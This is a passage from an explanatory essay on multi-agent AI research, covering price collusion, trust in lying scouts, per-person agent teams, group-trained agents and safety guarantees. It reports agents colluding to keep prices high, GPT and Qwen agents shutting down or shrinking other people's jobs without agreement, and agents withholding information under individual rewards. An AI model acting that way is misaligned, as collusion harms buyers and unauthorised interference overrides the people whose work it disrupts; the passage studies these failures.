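To study collusion, Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a market where each paid the same wholesale price of 10 and had to maximise its own profit. In the standard theory of such markets, buyers go to the cheapest seller, so competition pushes the price down towards 10. Agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

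Without any direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but ordinary competition can also produce identical prices. The matching is clear evidence of collusion only if prices stayed well above 10, and Anthropic doesn't report price levels.

Robots on a bridge are safer if they predict one another accurately, but when sellers do so, it helps them keep the price high. This harms buyers, who are not part of the group, so a safety limit that covered only the agents would not account for that harm.

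### Whom to believe

An agent can also explore through other agents' reports. It then doesn't have to try everything itself, but it depends on their honesty. In one test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world, and one of them lied at a set rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could find the liar by comparing reports. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

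This is easier than dealing with a learning opponent, because the scripted liar never changes its behavior. Every contradiction counts against it, and it can't build up trust before a lie that matters.

In another test, which required more trust, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and the facts that showed which was right were each known to only one agent. Over 400 runs per model, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups failed because their members did not share or believe the decisive facts.

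Making agents more trusting would help in the second test and hurt in the first. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* describes a similar trade-off. Teams of language models tend to average the views of experts and non-experts, and larger teams do this more. Averaging lowers a team's performance but protects it against members that try to mislead it.

### One agent for each person

In many settings, agents share a resource but work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served everyone with a team of agents, one per person, that could exchange messages. It tested five models in 77 scenarios. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 as a percentage of the best achievable result.

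| Shared resource | One agent for everyone | One agent per person | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | A leader with instructions to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for code changes before a release | 92% | 81% | Telling the agents the order of priority |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | Firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day |

The clinic instructions raised the team's result to 95.3%, above the single agent's. Coding agents have a similar problem. *CooperBench* (2026) reports that agents sharing a goal do much worse together than one agent with the same total workload.

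With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As teams of Sonnet 5 grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents from OpenAI's GPT and Alibaba's Qwen families shut down or shrank other people's jobs without agreement between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so training agents on the group's score alone might teach them to interfere.

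A fourth environment involved group meals and bookings. One person made a specific request, and other agents nearly always received it as a message, but the agent that placed the order had seen the request by then in only 47% to 67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues added a server check that blocked an order until the agent had read its messages. In reruns of failed cases, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 73.1% of the time with the check and 45.5% without it. Allowing only a leader to place the order hardly helped.

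The check works like a shield. Its condition is simple enough for a program to test, and it holds however the agents behave. But it guarantees only that the agent has received the information, which the agent may still ignore.

### Groups that train together

Some researchers now also train whole groups of agents. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models in groups of four with a shared reward. In one task, the agents searched a tree of 391 rooms for an exit hidden in one of 27 end rooms. They learned to claim different branches and report the ones they had finished. Groups trained without messages succeeded 19 percentage points less often, and the rooms their members visited overlapped nearly twice as much.

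Each agent moved through its own copy of the rooms, so a wrong turn only wasted time. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn to coordinate exploration, but it does not show that they can do so without causing harm.

In a second task, each agent held one private number, and the group had to produce the complete list. Groups with a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time. When each agent earned a reward only for its own correct answer, the success rate was 13%, because sending a number helped only the others. Many agents learned to wait for their teammates' numbers and never send their own. Jha and colleagues trained each version only once, so some results might change with more runs.

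Training of this kind is no longer expensive. Hugging Face's tutorial on training groups of agents, *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), gives an example that takes about five hours on two data-centre processors and costs roughly $50.

In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a much larger model to act as a whole organisation. One agent is the chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, which share a workspace and a message board. All the agents use the same weights and learn from a collective reward. The researchers also tested versions saved at different points in training on situations the training had not explicitly covered.

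In a stag hunt for eight agents, each could take a guaranteed 4 tokens or join a hunt that paid more, but only if at least six joined. Between the first and last versions tested, the share that joined fell from 98% to 56%, and the average number of successful hunts in three rounds fell from 2.97 to 1.47. The agents wrote more about the risk that others might not join, but their written reasoning didn't become more selfish. In the climbing game, too, the risk that others won't coordinate can lead agents to choose a safer action with a lower payoff.

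In another game, agents could pay into a common pool. Between training steps 100 and 150, the average contribution fell from 81% to 31% of what they had. When the rules included a stage for punishing others, contributions stayed between 94% and 97% in every version. This stage kept the agents' behaviour steady while their weights changed, much as a shield would.

### What a guarantee would need

A drone in SafeMaC can stay safe because it can measure the danger in each cell, and neighbouring cells have similar levels of danger. In a shared workspace, no sensor measures the harm to a colleague's project, and one command may delete a single folder while another that differs by one character deletes everything on the disk. Without the continuity that Yang and colleagues' proof requires, an agent can't safely widen the range of actions it trusts.

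A safe starting point is also hard to find. Even doing nothing can be unsafe, because in the clinic it leaves an urgent patient without an appointment. A private copy of the files is better, because an agent can test a change there without damaging anyone's work. But other agents don't react to changes in a private copy, so the test is like measuring the bridge with only one robot on it.

The remaining gap is the lack of a limit on how fast other agents can change, which the calculation in the previous section required. In Zarov and colleagues' pool game, contributions fell by an average of one percentage point per training step. The two tests were 50 steps apart, so contributions may have fallen much faster at times. If a partner's probability of cooperating changed at the average rate, an observer who saw one decision per step could not reliably estimate it to better than about 0.32. Nobody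 has established such a limit for changes within a conversation, where a single message can completely change an agent's next action.
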